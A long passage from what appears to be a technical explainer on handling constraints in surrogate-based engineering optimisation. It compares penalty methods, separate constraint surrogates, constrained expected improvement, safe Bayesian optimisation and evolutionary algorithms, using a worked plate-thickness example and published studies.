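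The 6, 8 and 10 mm plates meet the stress limit by margins of 3.3, 7.5 and 10 MPa. The operation max(0, g) turns all three margins into zero, so the penalised objectives are 6, 8 and 10, the same as the thicknesses. A straight line through these values is Ĵ(x) = x, which contains no information about the limit, so the search goes to the 2 mm bound, where the true stress is 50 MPa. With the separate stress surrogate, the search at least stopped at 3.83 mm, because that surrogate was fitted to stresses that rose as the plates got thinner.

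Adding the 4 mm plate causes the opposite problem if the weight is large. With r = 10,000, its penalised objective is 50,004. The best straight line through the four totals falls by about 7,500 per millimetre, so the search returns the thickest plate allowed, 12 mm. A more flexible surrogate would do better, but it would still have to fit a drop of tens of thousands alongside differences of a few millimetres.

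Gramacy and colleagues make the same argument about Gaussian processes. Standard versions assume that a function varies in much the same way everywhere, but the squared term in the augmented Lagrangian exaggerates changes far outside the feasible region, and the max puts a kink at the region's edge. A surrogate of the total also has to learn how the objective and constraints combine, which the engineer already knows. They report that separate surrogates consistently did better than a surrogate of the total in their trials, but they give no figures for the comparison and add that none of their variants performed poorly.

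In *Effects of Surrogate Hybridization and Adaptive Sampling for Simulation-Based Optimization*, Ravutla, Bai and colleagues (2025) simulated two distillation columns that separate toluene from n-heptane. They wanted the lowest energy cost at which both products were at least 90 per cent pure. They added a penalty of 10,000 times any shortfall in purity to the energy cost. A product at 80 per cent purity would therefore add 1,000, while the best designs had energy costs of around 300. They ran about 3,550 simulations and used 3,000 of them to train neural networks to predict the total of energy cost and penalty. They then froze the networks and searched them with several solvers.

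With plain networks, the lowest predicted total was 69.7, but the simulation gave 277.0 for the same design. Both products met the purity requirement, so the true penalty was zero and 277.0 was all energy cost. The other four searches of plain networks also ended at feasible designs, with true totals about four to five times the predicted ones. Five more searches used hybrid surrogates, which correct a simpler model with a neural network. Four of these ended at feasible designs, three of which had much smaller errors. The fifth had a predicted total of 64.4, the lowest of all, but its n-heptane was only 78.1 per cent pure.

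The large penalty weight is one plausible cause of the errors. If the totals in the training data had a standard deviation of 3,000, a network that explained 99 per cent of their variance would still have a typical error of 300, as large as the energy cost. Ravutla and colleagues didn't fit separate surrogates for energy and purity, so their results don't show how much of the error came from fitting the two together. Their figures for infeasible designs also need care, because the reported true total for the failed design is only 434.0. At the stated weight, its purity shortfall would add a penalty of about 1,190, so that total cannot include the full penalty.

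The same researchers studied a process that captures carbon dioxide from air, where the simulation failed to finish for some settings. They gave each failed run a random cost above 300 and trained the networks on these values and the real costs. The networks explained more than 99 per cent of the variance. But four of the five designs that the solvers found on plain networks had predicted costs of only 88 to 93 and made the simulation fail.

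Separate surrogates also show which constraint is at its limit, which a single total does not. In the setting of *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025), the engineer can test the objective and each constraint independently, at different costs, so one cheap measurement is enough to improve one of the separate surrogates. A surrogate of the total needs measurements of the objective and every constraint for each new data point.

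The drawback is that the separate predictions must be combined. *Bayesian optimization under mixed constraints with a slack-variable augmented Lagrangian* (2016) points out that even when these predictions have independent normal distributions, the distribution of their combined total is hard to calculate. Gramacy and colleagues estimate it by drawing random values from each surrogate and averaging. They also warn against saving effort by adding the raw constraint values together and fitting one surrogate to the sum. A design that is 5 units over one limit and 5 units under another would have a sum of zero and appear to pass.

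A separate surrogate for the constraint does not always get smooth data either. In the groundwater problem that Gramacy and colleagues study, the simulator outputs the amount of contaminant that escapes, which is never negative. Every feasible design therefore has a constraint value of zero, so the surrogate cannot be trained to predict how close any of them is to violating the constraint.

### Constraints that need no surrogate

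Some constraints take almost no computation to check. A limit on the total length of a machine, for example, needs only addition. There is no reason to learn such a constraint from data, because an exact calculation produces no false-feasible or false-infeasible designs.

Abouhussein, Islam and Peet (2021), in *A Constraint Handling Approach with Guaranteed Feasibility for Surrogate Based Optimization*, fit a Gaussian process to the objective alone. In each round, their search generates 4,000 candidate designs, half spread over the whole design space and half close to the current point. It calculates the constraints exactly for all 4,000 and drops every candidate that breaks one. It then uses the surrogate to rank the rest, favouring designs that have a good predicted objective and are far from those already tested, and runs the full simulation on the top-ranked design. This is a death penalty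 based on the true constraints, so no infeasible design reaches the simulation.

One experiment compared an exact version of the search with a penalty version, which gave infeasible designs a value of one million and left the surrogate to fit it. Each result is an average over 1,000 runs on problems with two variables. On the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley whose lowest value is zero, the exact version needed 32 evaluations and came within 0.00003 of the minimum. The penalty version used 99 evaluations and was still 8.24 away, about a third of the function's range inside the feasible region. On the Rastrigin function, which has many dips, both versions ended with relative errors of about 0.4 per cent, but the exact version took 226 evaluations and the penalty version took 466.

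A genetic algorithm given the same penalty of one million on the Rosenbrock function also came very close to the minimum, though it needed 1,904 evaluations. It had no surrogate and only had to rank designs, so the size of the penalty made no difference, whereas the penalty caused problems when a smooth surrogate had to fit it.

*Exploiting Separability in Multi-Scale Grey-Box Bayesian Optimization* (Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2026) goes further and solves the known part of a problem exactly. Its 13 test problems each combine an expensive function of one or two variables with known equations for the rest. Bayesian optimisation chooses the inputs to the expensive function, and a conventional solver then finds the best values of the other variables subject to the known constraints. The comparison method fits one Gaussian process to a penalised objective over all the variables. In a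 distillation problem with three constraints, the exact method's final objective value was on average 0.0034 from the best possible, compared with 3,622 for the penalty method.

With one of the two solvers that Hammond and colleagues tried, the exact method did better than the penalty method on all 13 problems. Exact constraints account for only part of the difference, because the exact method also had an easier search, with a surrogate that covered only two of the five variables in the distillation problem. With the other solver, it did worse than the penalty method on a problem with very small feasible regions, which the solver's random steps tended to overshoot. If the known constraints cannot be met for some values of the expensive variables, the exact method records a large penalty value, which the surrogate then has to fit.

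Most real problems mix both kinds of constraint. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, set limits on mirror reflectivity and on the distances between components by restricting what the search can choose, so no design can break them. The light power hitting each component depends on the whole detector, and only a slow simulator can calculate it. A neural network therefore predicts each power separately, and the penalty uses those predictions. The penalty jumps by about 10 as soon as the predicted power passes the component's limit. Fewer than 5 per cent of the random designs in the first training set met all the power limits. After each round of searching, the researchers checked the designs they kept with the slow simulator and added the results to the training data.

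## Bayesian optimisation

The acquisition function in Bayesian optimisation takes account of the surrogate's uncertainty as well as its prediction. Bayesian optimisation therefore sometimes tests a design that will probably fail but would be worth a lot if it succeeded.

### The Gaussian process

Before any test, a Gaussian process starts with an assumed average stress, a typical deviation from that average, and a kernel, which sets how closely the deviations at two designs are correlated. With the usual kernels, the correlation is almost 1 for nearly identical designs and falls towards zero as the designs get further apart. The kernel's length scale determines how quickly it falls.

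Suppose the assumed average is 15 MPa, the typical deviation is 5 MPa, and a single test gives 25 MPa. For another design whose correlation with the tested one is r, the process gives:

predicted stress = 15 + r × (25 − 15)

standard deviation = 5 × √(1 − r²)

After the test, a nearby design with r = 0.8 has a predicted stress of 23 MPa and a standard deviation of 3 MPa. A distant design with r = 0.1 has a predicted stress of 16 MPa and a standard deviation of 5.0 MPa, almost the same as before the test.

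With more tests, the same calculation needs matrices. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the standard formulas for an assumed average of zero. With an average of m they become:

μ(x) = m + kᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹(y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹k

μ(x) is the prediction and σ(x) is its standard deviation. The vector y holds the test results, k holds the covariances between x and the tested designs, and K holds the covariances among the tested designs. I is the identity matrix, and v is the variance of the measurement noise, which is zero for a deterministic simulation.

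The second formula doesn't contain the test results y, so for given kernel settings, the uncertainty at a design depends on where the engineer has tested, not on the results. Surprising results change the uncertainty only when the program re-estimates the typical deviation and the length scale, which it usually does as the search goes on.

### Choosing the next test

The simplest rule is to test the design with the best predicted value. Gramacy tries this on a two-variable benchmark with several valleys, repeating the search 100 times from different samples of 12 tests. The searches ended in three or four different valleys, because the rule ignores uncertainty and mostly refines the best design found so far.

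Expected improvement is the most common alternative. If f_min is the lowest objective value among the feasible designs tested so far, a new design improves on it by f_min − f(x), or by zero if it is no better. Averaging that improvement over the process's prediction gives:

EI(x) = (f_min − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (f_min − μ)/σ

Φ and φ are the cumulative normal distribution and the bell curve, as before. Suppose the best weight so far is 10 kg. Design A has a predicted weight of 9.5 kg with a standard deviation of 0.2 kg, and its expected improvement is 0.50 kg. Design B has a predicted weight of 11 kg with a standard deviation of 3 kg. B is probably worse than the current best, but it could be much better. Its expected improvement is 0.76 kg, so the program tests B. A rule based only on the probability of improvement would choose A, which has a 99 per cent chance of improving on 10 kg,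 compared with 37 per cent for B. Gramacy's chapter warns that this rule can lead to very small steps.

For a learned constraint, the engineer fits a separate Gaussian process to g(x), with prediction μ_g and standard deviation σ_g. The probability that the design is feasible is then:

P(x) = Φ(−μ_g/σ_g)

If a plate has a predicted stress of 18 MPa with a standard deviation of 4 MPa, and the limit is 20 MPa, then μ_g is −2 and P is Φ(0.5), or 0.69. A penalty based only on the predicted stress would be zero for this plate, because 18 is below 20, but the plate has a 31 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. At a predicted stress of 21 MPa, the penalty would apply even though the plate would have a 40 per cent chance of meeting the limit.

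Constrained expected improvement multiplies EI(x) by the probability of satisfying each constraint, assuming the constraints' errors are independent. A design with three constraints and a probability of 0.69 for each keeps a third of its expected improvement. This product marks down designs at the limit of a constraint, where the probability of feasibility is one half and where the best design often lies. In *Fast and accurate Bayesian optimization with pre-trained transformers for constrained engineering problems*, Yu, Picard and Ahmed (2025) also tried a version that doubles each probability and caps it at 1, so that a design predicted to be exactly at the limit is not marked down.

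### One cycle on the plate

The plate from the previous section has a true stress of 100/x MPa and a limit of 20 MPa, and was tested at 6, 8 and 10 mm. A penalised search using the best straight-line fit to those tests chose a 3.83 mm plate, whose true stress is about 30 per cent over the limit.

Suppose a simplified Gaussian process uses that line as its prediction for plates thinner than 6 mm. Its standard deviation is 4 MPa times the square root of how many millimetres thinner the plate is than 6 mm. The objective is the thickness, which needs no surrogate, so the improvement over the 6 mm plate is the thickness saved.

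| Thickness (mm) | Predicted stress (MPa) | Standard deviation (MPa) | Probability of feasibility | Saving × probability (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 17.2 | 2.8 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 18.1 | 4.0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 19.7 | 5.7 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 6.9 | 0.42 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 23.1 | 8.0 | 0.35 | 1.40 |

The program tests the 2 mm plate, which has only a 35 per cent chance of passing but would save 4 mm. The true stress is 50 MPa.

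After refitting, the prediction is a straight line from 50 MPa at 2 mm to 16.7 MPa at 6 mm, and the standard deviation falls to zero at both ends. The predicted stress of the 3.83 mm plate rises from 20 to 35 MPa, so the search no longer selects it. The product of saving and probability is now highest at about 5.6 mm, where the test gives 17.9 MPa. The next round selects about 5.3 mm, where the test gives 18.8 MPa. After three new tests, the engineer has a passing plate about 7 per cent thicker than the optimal one.

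The failed test also made the surrogate overestimate stress for a while. It raised the predicted stress of the 5 mm plate, the true optimum, to 25 MPa and cut that plate's probability of feasibility to 0.07. The two tests that passed brought the prediction down to 22 MPa, and further tests nearby would bring it closer to the true 20 MPa.

### Searching from infeasible designs

Sometimes every design in the initial sample violates a constraint, so there is no feasible f_min to improve on. Chaiyotha and Krityakierne (2020), in *A Comparative Study of Infill Sampling Criteria for Computationally Expensive Constrained Optimization*, ran searches on nine benchmarks, each starting from ten infeasible designs. Until a feasible design was found, constrained improvement tested the design with the highest probability of feasibility. A variant instead tested the design with the largest expected reduction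 in the worst violation, and more of its early tests were in infeasible regions. Both rules found a feasible design in all 20 runs on every benchmark, but the variant usually took longer. For a turbine disc, Yuan Jin, Zheyi Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Constraint Handling in Bayesian Optimization*, instead ran extra tests until one design was feasible. Constrained improvement then did about as well overall as the augmented Lagrangian.

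Constrained improvement can also settle too early on one feasible region. Gramacy's chapter shows this on a problem with one variable, where an infeasible stretch separates two feasible ones. After 17 tests the search had hardly explored the left-hand stretch, although the best design was there. Each test on the right improved the surrogate there, and the search kept returning for the chance of another small gain. A more complex rule scores a test by how much it would reduce the expected improvement still available across all feasible designs. It explored both sides and needed about 30 tests to establish that the best design was on the left. Constrained improvement takes longer, though the chapter describes the difference as far from stark.

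### When the stated uncertainty is too small

The standard deviations in the plate example were larger than the test data alone would suggest. The three original tests lie within 0.6 MPa of the fitted line, and an engineer judging only from those errors would estimate a standard deviation of about 0.7 MPa. With that value at every thickness, Bayesian optimisation would choose a 4.3 mm plate, with a predicted stress of 19.2 MPa and an 87 per cent probability of feasibility. The plate's true stress is 23.3 MPa, about six standard deviations above the prediction.

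During the search, this mistake wastes one test, because the program refits the surrogate with the result. But if the engineer returns the design with the best predicted value after the budget has run out, no further test corrects the error. This final choice is a search on a fixed surrogate, however carefully the program chose the earlier tests. The engineer can avoid the problem by returning the best design that has passed its test.

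Understated uncertainty can also stop the search from correcting its errors. If the Gaussian process predicts high stress in a good region with a small standard deviation, the probability of feasibility there is almost zero and the program never tests it. This is the false-infeasible error of the previous section, and confident predictions make it last longer.

### A penalty compared with constrained improvement

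Bayesian optimisation can also use a penalty, by fitting one Gaussian process to the penalised objective. This has the drawbacks described earlier for any surrogate of the penalised total. In particular, a smooth fit spreads the penalty from infeasible designs to nearby feasible ones.

Yu and colleagues compared this approach with constrained improvement on 15 problems, nine of them from engineering. They ran one problem with 2, 6 and 10 variables, which made 17 test cases. They ran each method 50 times on each case, with 200 new tests per run. The penalty was the sum of squared violations multiplied by a weight, which started at 1 and grew by half whenever five tests in a row brought no improvement.

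They tried both approaches with Gaussian processes and with a prior-data fitted network, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets. Given the test results so far, the network outputs a prediction and its uncertainty without any refitting. In 11 of the 17 cases, every method found a feasible design in every trial. The largest differences were in two cases, where the percentages of trials that found a feasible design were:

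| Surrogate and method | Heat exchanger | Ackley, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, penalty | 2 | 32 |
| Gaussian process, constrained improvement | 80 | 86 |
| Pre-trained network, penalty | 40 | 92 |
| Pre-trained network, constrained improvement | 100 | 94 |

The harm done by the penalty depended on the surrogate. On the Ackley function, replacing the Gaussian process with the pre-trained network raised the penalty method's success rate from 32 to 92 per cent, slightly above the rate for constrained improvement with Gaussian processes. The network with a penalty ranked second overall for the quality of the designs found, behind the same network with constrained improvement.

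The experiment also varied both the way constraints were handled and what the surrogates modelled. The penalty method fitted a single surrogate to the total, while constrained improvement fitted the objective and each constraint separately, so the results don't show how a penalty calculated from separate surrogates would have done. The percentages measure how often a search found any feasible design, not how often a surrogate wrongly accepted an infeasible one.

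Separate Gaussian processes take longer to run than a penalty. Over 200 tests, constrained improvement took an average of 648 seconds of computing and the penalty took 37, not counting the tests themselves. Constrained improvement therefore needs about three seconds per test, which matters little beside the 36 to 160 hours that Yu and colleagues cite for one car-crash simulation.

### Simulations that fail to finish

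For some designs the simulation crashes or never converges, so the engineer gets no stress value. This is a hidden constraint, which the engineer discovers only when a run fails. The failure doesn't indicate how far the design is from one that would work. Hidden constraints can rule out much of the design space. *Surrogate-Based Optimization of System Architectures Subject to Hidden Constraints* (Bussemaker, Saves and colleagues, 2025) cites an airfoil problem in which 82 per cent of the tested points failed.

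The easiest response to failed runs is to discard them, but the surrogate then has no record of them, and the search may propose the same failing design repeatedly. Another option is to invent a result for each failed run, which gave poor results in the carbon-capture study described earlier. A third is to fit another surrogate that predicts the probability that a run will finish.

Bussemaker and colleagues compared versions of all three ways of handling failed runs on 18 test problems. They measured each search's distance from the best known result, summed over the whole search. Compared with discarding the failed runs, giving each one a pessimistic value, one standard deviation worse than the surrogate's prediction, reduced this total by 33 per cent on average. Predicting which runs would fail reduced it by 44 per cent with a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) and by 38 per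 cent with a Gaussian process.

They then varied the minimum probability of finishing that a run needed before the program would try it. Raising this threshold reduced the number of failed runs but made the search worse, because the program stopped exploring near the edge of the failing region. They recommend a threshold of 25 per cent, which lets the program try designs with up to a 75 per cent chance of failing.

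With that threshold they searched for a jet engine that burns the least fuel for its thrust. The problem had 15 design variables, including whether to have a fan and how many compressor stages to use, and the simulation failed for about half of all randomly chosen engines. Both prediction methods found the best known engine within 300 simulations, including 113 for the initial sample. An earlier search with a genetic algorithm had found the same engine when allowed 3,250 simulations, though it might have needed fewer.

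### Many constraints and small feasible regions

Multiplying probabilities works poorly with dozens of constraints. A design with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of 39 independent constraints has less than a 2 per cent chance of meeting them all, so constrained improvement is close to zero almost everywhere and does little to guide the search.

Ascia, Raponi and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization*, propose a method called FuRBO for such problems. It limits each round of the search to a box, called a trust region, which it places as follows:

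1. Take the best design tested so far, or the one with the smallest violation if none is feasible.
2. Scatter random points, called inspectors, in a ball around it.
3. Rank the inspectors using the surrogates. Those predicted to be feasible come first, in order of predicted objective, and the rest follow in order of their largest predicted violation.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains the top 10 per cent.
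5. Choose the next designs to test from inside the box.

For the last step, FuRBO uses Thompson sampling, which draws random functions from the Gaussian processes, each consistent with the tests so far, and picks the design that is best under those functions. FuRBO doubles the ball's radius after two successful rounds and halves it after three unsuccessful ones. It evaluates the inspectors with surrogate predictions alone, so they require no true tests.

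An older method, SCBO, searches within a box centred on the best tested design. FuRBO can move the box towards a region that the constraint surrogates predict to be feasible, even if no test has yet found a feasible design there. Ascia and colleagues compared the two on nine benchmark functions with 40 variables and a limit of 1,200 tests. With 39 constraints, FuRBO found feasible designs on eight of the nine functions and SCBO on none. With 69 constraints, FuRBO found them on one function, and with 189, neither method found any. On a spring-design problem with only three variables, SCBO did slightly better for most of the search.

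They also tested constrained improvement without a trust region on three functions with ten variables. On the simplest function, the average gap between the final design and the true optimum was 829, compared with 14 for SCBO and 7 for FuRBO. FuRBO did worse when its starting ball was too small to cover the design space, because it concentrated on one area before finding where the feasible designs were.

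### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Some true tests are physical experiments, where a failure can do harm. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), for example, each test is a trial of new controller settings for a four-rotor drone. Safe Bayesian optimisation tries to ensure that every design it tests is feasible, not just the final one. Its best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015.

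SafeOpt starts from at least one design that the engineer already knows to be safe. After each test, it calculates an upper bound on the stress at every design:

u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

It treats a design as safe only if u(x) is within the limit, which is how *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) gives the rule. Among the safe designs, it considers those that might be the best and those whose results might show that more designs are safe. It then tests the one with the greatest uncertainty.

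With β = 2, a plate with a predicted stress of 18 MPa and a standard deviation of 4 MPa has an upper bound of 26 MPa, so SafeOpt would not test it. In the plate example, the thinnest plate it could test first is 5.83 mm, whereas constrained improvement went straight to 2 mm. SafeOpt proceeds in small steps from what is known and cannot cross an unsafe region to reach a separate safe one. It guarantees, with a probability that the engineer chooses in advance, such as 99 per cent, that no test in the entire search is unsafe and that the search approaches the best design reachable through safe ones.

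Fiedler and colleagues explain why an ordinary multiple of the standard deviation doesn't support that guarantee. A two-standard-deviation bound describes one design at one moment, but the bound has to hold for all designs and all rounds at once. The Gaussian process also treats the stress function as a random draw, whereas the real function is fixed and may be unlike anything the kernel makes likely. A commonly used value of β that meets the requirement is:

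β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

δ is the accepted probability of any failure, R limits the measurement noise, and γ measures how much information the tests so far could have provided. B is an upper bound on the function's norm, a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply than the kernel assumes. The original algorithm also needs a known limit on how fast the function can change between neighbouring designs, called a Lipschitz constant.

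Choosing B is the main practical difficulty. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that too low a value can lead to unsafe tests, while too high a value makes the search overcautious. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), B cannot currently be derived from ordinary engineering knowledge, and experiments with an invalid value produced significant safety violations. Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they know of replaced the required bounds with rules of thumb, which voids the guarantee.

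One response is to estimate the norm from the test data. *PACSBO* does this, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a proof of safety for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates it. Fiedler and colleagues instead base safety on the Lipschitz constant alone, which an engineer can interpret directly. The 6 mm plate has a stress of 16.7 MPa, which is 3.3 MPa below the 20 MPa limit. If the stress can rise by at most 5 MPa for each millimetre removed, every plate down to 5.33 mm is safe, and the true stress there is 18.8 MPa. But an engineer who wrongly assumed 2 MPa per millimetre would accept a 4.33 mm plate, with a true stress of 23.1 MPa. The guarantee still depends on an assumption that the engineer cannot fully check against the data but can compare with experience.

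### Bayesian optimisation on a frozen surrogate

When Bayesian optimisation searches a frozen surrogate, the error of its Gaussian process has two parts:

true stress − μ(x) = (true stress − frozen prediction) + (frozen prediction − μ(x))

The standard deviation σ(x) describes only the second part. More calls to the frozen model reduce that part towards zero but do not change the first.

Suppose the frozen surrogate is the straight line fitted to the three plates. After a few calls to it, a new Gaussian process reproduces the line almost exactly. At 3.9 mm it might predict 19.9 MPa with a standard deviation of 0.05 MPa, which gives a probability of feasibility of about 0.99. The true stress is 25.6 MPa. The process in the table above, fitted only to the three real tests, would have given that plate a probability of 0.51. The probability has risen even though the engineer has no new information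 about real plates. SafeOpt would make the same error, because the prediction plus two standard deviations is still just within the limit.

If an engineer can't run new tests, it is better to fit the Gaussian process directly to the original test results and then keep it fixed. Its standard deviation still grows with distance from those tests, so requiring a high probability of feasibility can keep the search close to them. This protection depends on good kernel settings, and the search will favour designs where the process underestimates its error.

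With a frozen surrogate, Bayesian optimisation also loses the main advantage of needing few evaluations. A call to the surrogate usually takes a fraction of a second, less than a Gaussian process needs to choose the next design, so the engineer can run a search that makes tens of thousands of calls.

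## Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies

Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies can make use of many calls to the surrogate. Both score a group of designs and generate the next group from the higher-rated ones. They use only the scores, so a design that the surrogate overrates shapes the next group just as a truly good design would.

### Selection, crossover and mutation

A genetic algorithm begins with a population of perhaps 100 random designs and repeats four steps:

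1. Score every design, for example with the penalised objective.
2. Select parents, favouring designs with better scores.
3. Cross pairs of parents, so that each child combines values from both.
4. Mutate the children by changing some of their values at random, then let them replace the old population.

Many programs also carry the best design over unchanged, a practice called elitism.

The binary tournament is a simple way to select parents. The program draws two designs at random, makes the better one a parent, and repeats this until it has enough parents. It can compare designs by the penalised objective or by Deb's feasibility rules.

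In the plate example with a 20 MPa limit, the straight line fitted to three tests gives a minimum acceptable thickness of 3.83 mm, but the true minimum is 5 mm. Suppose a population contains 99 plates between 5 and 12 mm thick and one that is 3.9 mm thick. The thin plate's true stress is 25.6 MPa, but the line predicts 19.9 MPa, so the plate receives no penalty and, as the thinnest, wins every tournament it enters.

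### How one false-feasible design takes over

Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, calculated how fast the best-scoring design spreads when selection acts alone, without crossover or mutation. In a tournament between s designs, the best one fails to win only if all s draws miss it. If the other designs make up a share Q of the population in one generation, they therefore make up Qˢ in the next. Starting from a share P₀, the best design's expected share after t generations is:

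P(t) = 1 − (1 − P₀)^(sᵗ)

With binary tournaments, the single 3.9 mm plate has about 8 copies after three generations, 47 after six and 92 after eight. The takeover time is the number of generations until copies of the best design fill the population. Goldberg and Deb count the population as full when only one other design is left, and their approximation for a population of n is:

takeover time = (ln n + ln(ln n)) / ln s

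For n = 100 and s = 2 this gives 8.8 generations. A population of 1,000 takes only four generations longer, so a bigger population doesn't delay a false-feasible design for long. Tournaments between four designs halve the time.

Takeover time varies widely under other selection rules. For Genitor, a program that creates one child at a time and removes the worst design each time, the formula gives as few as 2.3 generations for a population of 100, counting 100 children as a generation. Under proportionate selection, where a design's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, takeover needs about 460 generations if the scores are spread evenly between zero and the maximum.

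These figures are averages. In the first generation, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of the 100 binary tournaments draws the 3.9 mm plate, which then disappears. Elitism prevents this loss. Goldberg and Deb also caution that a full genetic algorithm will not reach the global optimum in the takeover time, because it first has to assemble good combinations of values through crossover. The 3.9 mm plate needs no such assembly because it is already complete. Mutation produces slightly thinner and thicker versions of it, selection favours the thinner ones that still appear to pass, and the population drifts towards 3.83 mm.

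Takeover also removes the designs that truly pass. If an engineer tests the final 3.83 mm plate and corrects the surrogate, the population may no longer contain anything near 5 mm, so the search would have to find that region again by mutation.

### Crossover at a predicted boundary

For numerical variables, crossover often blends two parents, x₁ and x₂, into a child a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂, where a is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one parent is the 5 mm plate, which truly passes, and the other is a 3.4 mm plate, which the surrogate predicts to fail at 20.7 MPa. (Such a plate can become a parent if the penalty is light or if it is compared with an even worse plate in its tournament.) If a is equally likely to take any value, the child has a 73 per cent chance of falling between 3.83 and 5 mm, where the surrogate predicts a pass but the plate truly fails. In the remaining cases the surrogate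 correctly predicts a failure. Crossover thus keeps producing designs between the predicted limit and the true one, and selection favours the thinnest that appear to pass.

When the surrogate is too cautious, the search penalises children that would pass the true test. In the four-plate example, where the predicted limit is 5.39 mm, parents of 4.5 and 6 mm have a 26 per cent chance of producing such a child, between 5 and 5.39 mm.

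Another kind of crossover swaps whole values, so a child might take its thickness from one parent and its hole radius from the other. A thin plate with a small hole and a thick plate with a large hole may both pass, while their child is a thin plate with a large hole. The training data covers each value but may not cover the combination, and a check that every variable lies within its tested range would miss this.

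### Sampling and recentring in evolution strategies

The best-known modern evolution strategy is the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES. Instead of carrying a population forward, it keeps a normal distribution over designs, with a centre m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C that describes the shape of the cloud. Each generation has four steps:

1. Draw λ designs, xₖ = m + σzₖ, where each zₖ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C.
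2. Rank the designs by score.
3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the best μ designs.
4. Reshape C so that steps like the successful ones become more likely. Increase σ if recent moves of the centre point the same way, and reduce it if they cancel out.

Suppose the centre is at 5 mm, the step size is 0.5 mm, and the program draws plates of 4.2, 4.6, 4.9, 5.1, 5.5 and 5.9 mm. All six appear to pass on the fitted line, so the three thinnest rank highest. Averaging those three with equal weights puts the new centre at 4.57 mm, where the true stress is 21.9 MPa. The next move is likely to be in the same direction, so the strategy lengthens its steps as it leaves the region the engineer has tested. It settles only when the penalty below 3.83 mm stops thinner plates from ranking higher.

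The average in step 3 gives some protection against an isolated error. One overrated design among three equally weighted parents contributes only a third of the new centre, and it leaves no exact copies. If its neighbours don't share the error, they will probably rank poorly in the next sample and the centre will move away again. But the line fitted to the plates underestimates stress everywhere between 3.83 and 5 mm, so all three parents in the example are false-feasible and averaging them doesn't correct the error.

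### Scores without an error estimate

Tournament selection and recentring do not use the standard deviation that Bayesian optimisation uses to mark down uncertain designs. The σ in CMA-ES measures how widely the algorithm samples, not how wrong the surrogate might be, and it shrinks as the search settles on an optimum, whether true or false. A population of nearly identical designs is not independent evidence that those designs are good, since they may all descend from a single ancestor that the surrogate overrated.

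An engineer can add an error estimate from outside the surrogate. *GPSAF* (Blank and Deb, 2022) does this for any population-based method. It generates several sets of candidates and keeps those that the surrogate scores best. It then runs a copy of the search on the surrogate for some further generations, groups the designs visited around the nearest candidates, and holds a knockout tournament within each group. The tournaments compare predicted scores after adding random noise based on the surrogate's past errors. Some winners replace the original candidates, and the whole set then gets a true evaluation, which updates the record of errors.

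If past errors had a standard deviation of 4 MPa, the 3.9 mm plate would appear to pass in only about half of the noisy comparisons, whereas it passes every time without noise. Because the record of past errors comes partly from designs that the search proposed, it is more relevant than an average error on random designs. It can still understate the error in a region that the search has only just entered.

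### Evolution control

The older remedy is evolution control, which mixes true tests with surrogate scores, as described earlier. Jin distinguishes individual-based control, in which some designs in each generation get a true test, from generation-based control, in which the surrogate scores every design for some generations and then a whole generation gets true tests. In both forms, the program refits the surrogate with the results.

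Individual-based control has to catch an overrated design before it spreads. Suppose the program tests ten plates out of 100 in each generation. If it tests the ten with the best predictions, it finds the 3.9 mm plate at once. If it picks ten at random, it has a 10 per cent chance of testing the plate while there is only one copy. Three generations later, when there are eight copies, the chance of testing at least one is 58 per cent.

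The interval between true tests matters in the same way under generation-based control. If takeover takes nine generations and the program runs true tests every ten, copies of one false-feasible design could fill the population before the next test. The NK-landscape experiment described earlier ran 50 generations between true tests.

The simplest way to set the share of true tests is to fix it in advance. Jin objects that the surrogate's accuracy can change a great deal during a search, and reports that running true tests at a fixed interval can cause strong oscillation when the errors are large. The search follows the surrogate to a bad region, the true tests bring it back, and the refitted surrogate may then lead it to another bad region. An adaptive scheme divides the search into cycles of a fixed number of generations and changes how many generations in each cycle get true tests. The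 number rises after a cycle of poor predictions and falls after a cycle of accurate ones. Jin and colleagues add that their generation-based framework suits parallel computers, which can simulate a whole generation at once.

Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff, in *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks*, compared four ways of choosing designs for true tests. They used a version of CMA-ES that keeps three parents, with a small neural network as the surrogate, retrained on the 50 most recent true tests. Each run had a budget of 1,200 true tests, and they ran each method 20 times on three functions with ten variables. The four rules were:

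- **Best strategy:** generate 12 designs, test the six with the best predictions, and choose parents from all 12.
- **Pre-selection:** generate 24 designs, test the 12 with the best predictions, and choose parents only from those 12.
- **Clustering:** sort 12 designs into six groups of similar designs, test the one nearest the centre of each group, and choose parents from all 12.
- **Clustering with best strategy:** form the same six groups, but test the design with the best prediction in each.

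On the sphere function, a smooth bowl, every rule except "best strategy" did significantly better than plain CMA-ES, which uses no surrogate. The rules did not differ significantly from one another. On the Ackley function, results varied widely between runs for every rule except pre-selection, which beat plain CMA-ES in almost all 20 runs. On the Rosenbrock valley, none of the rules improved results significantly until the researchers also optimised the structure of the network. Gräning and colleagues judge pre-selection the most stable of the four rules.

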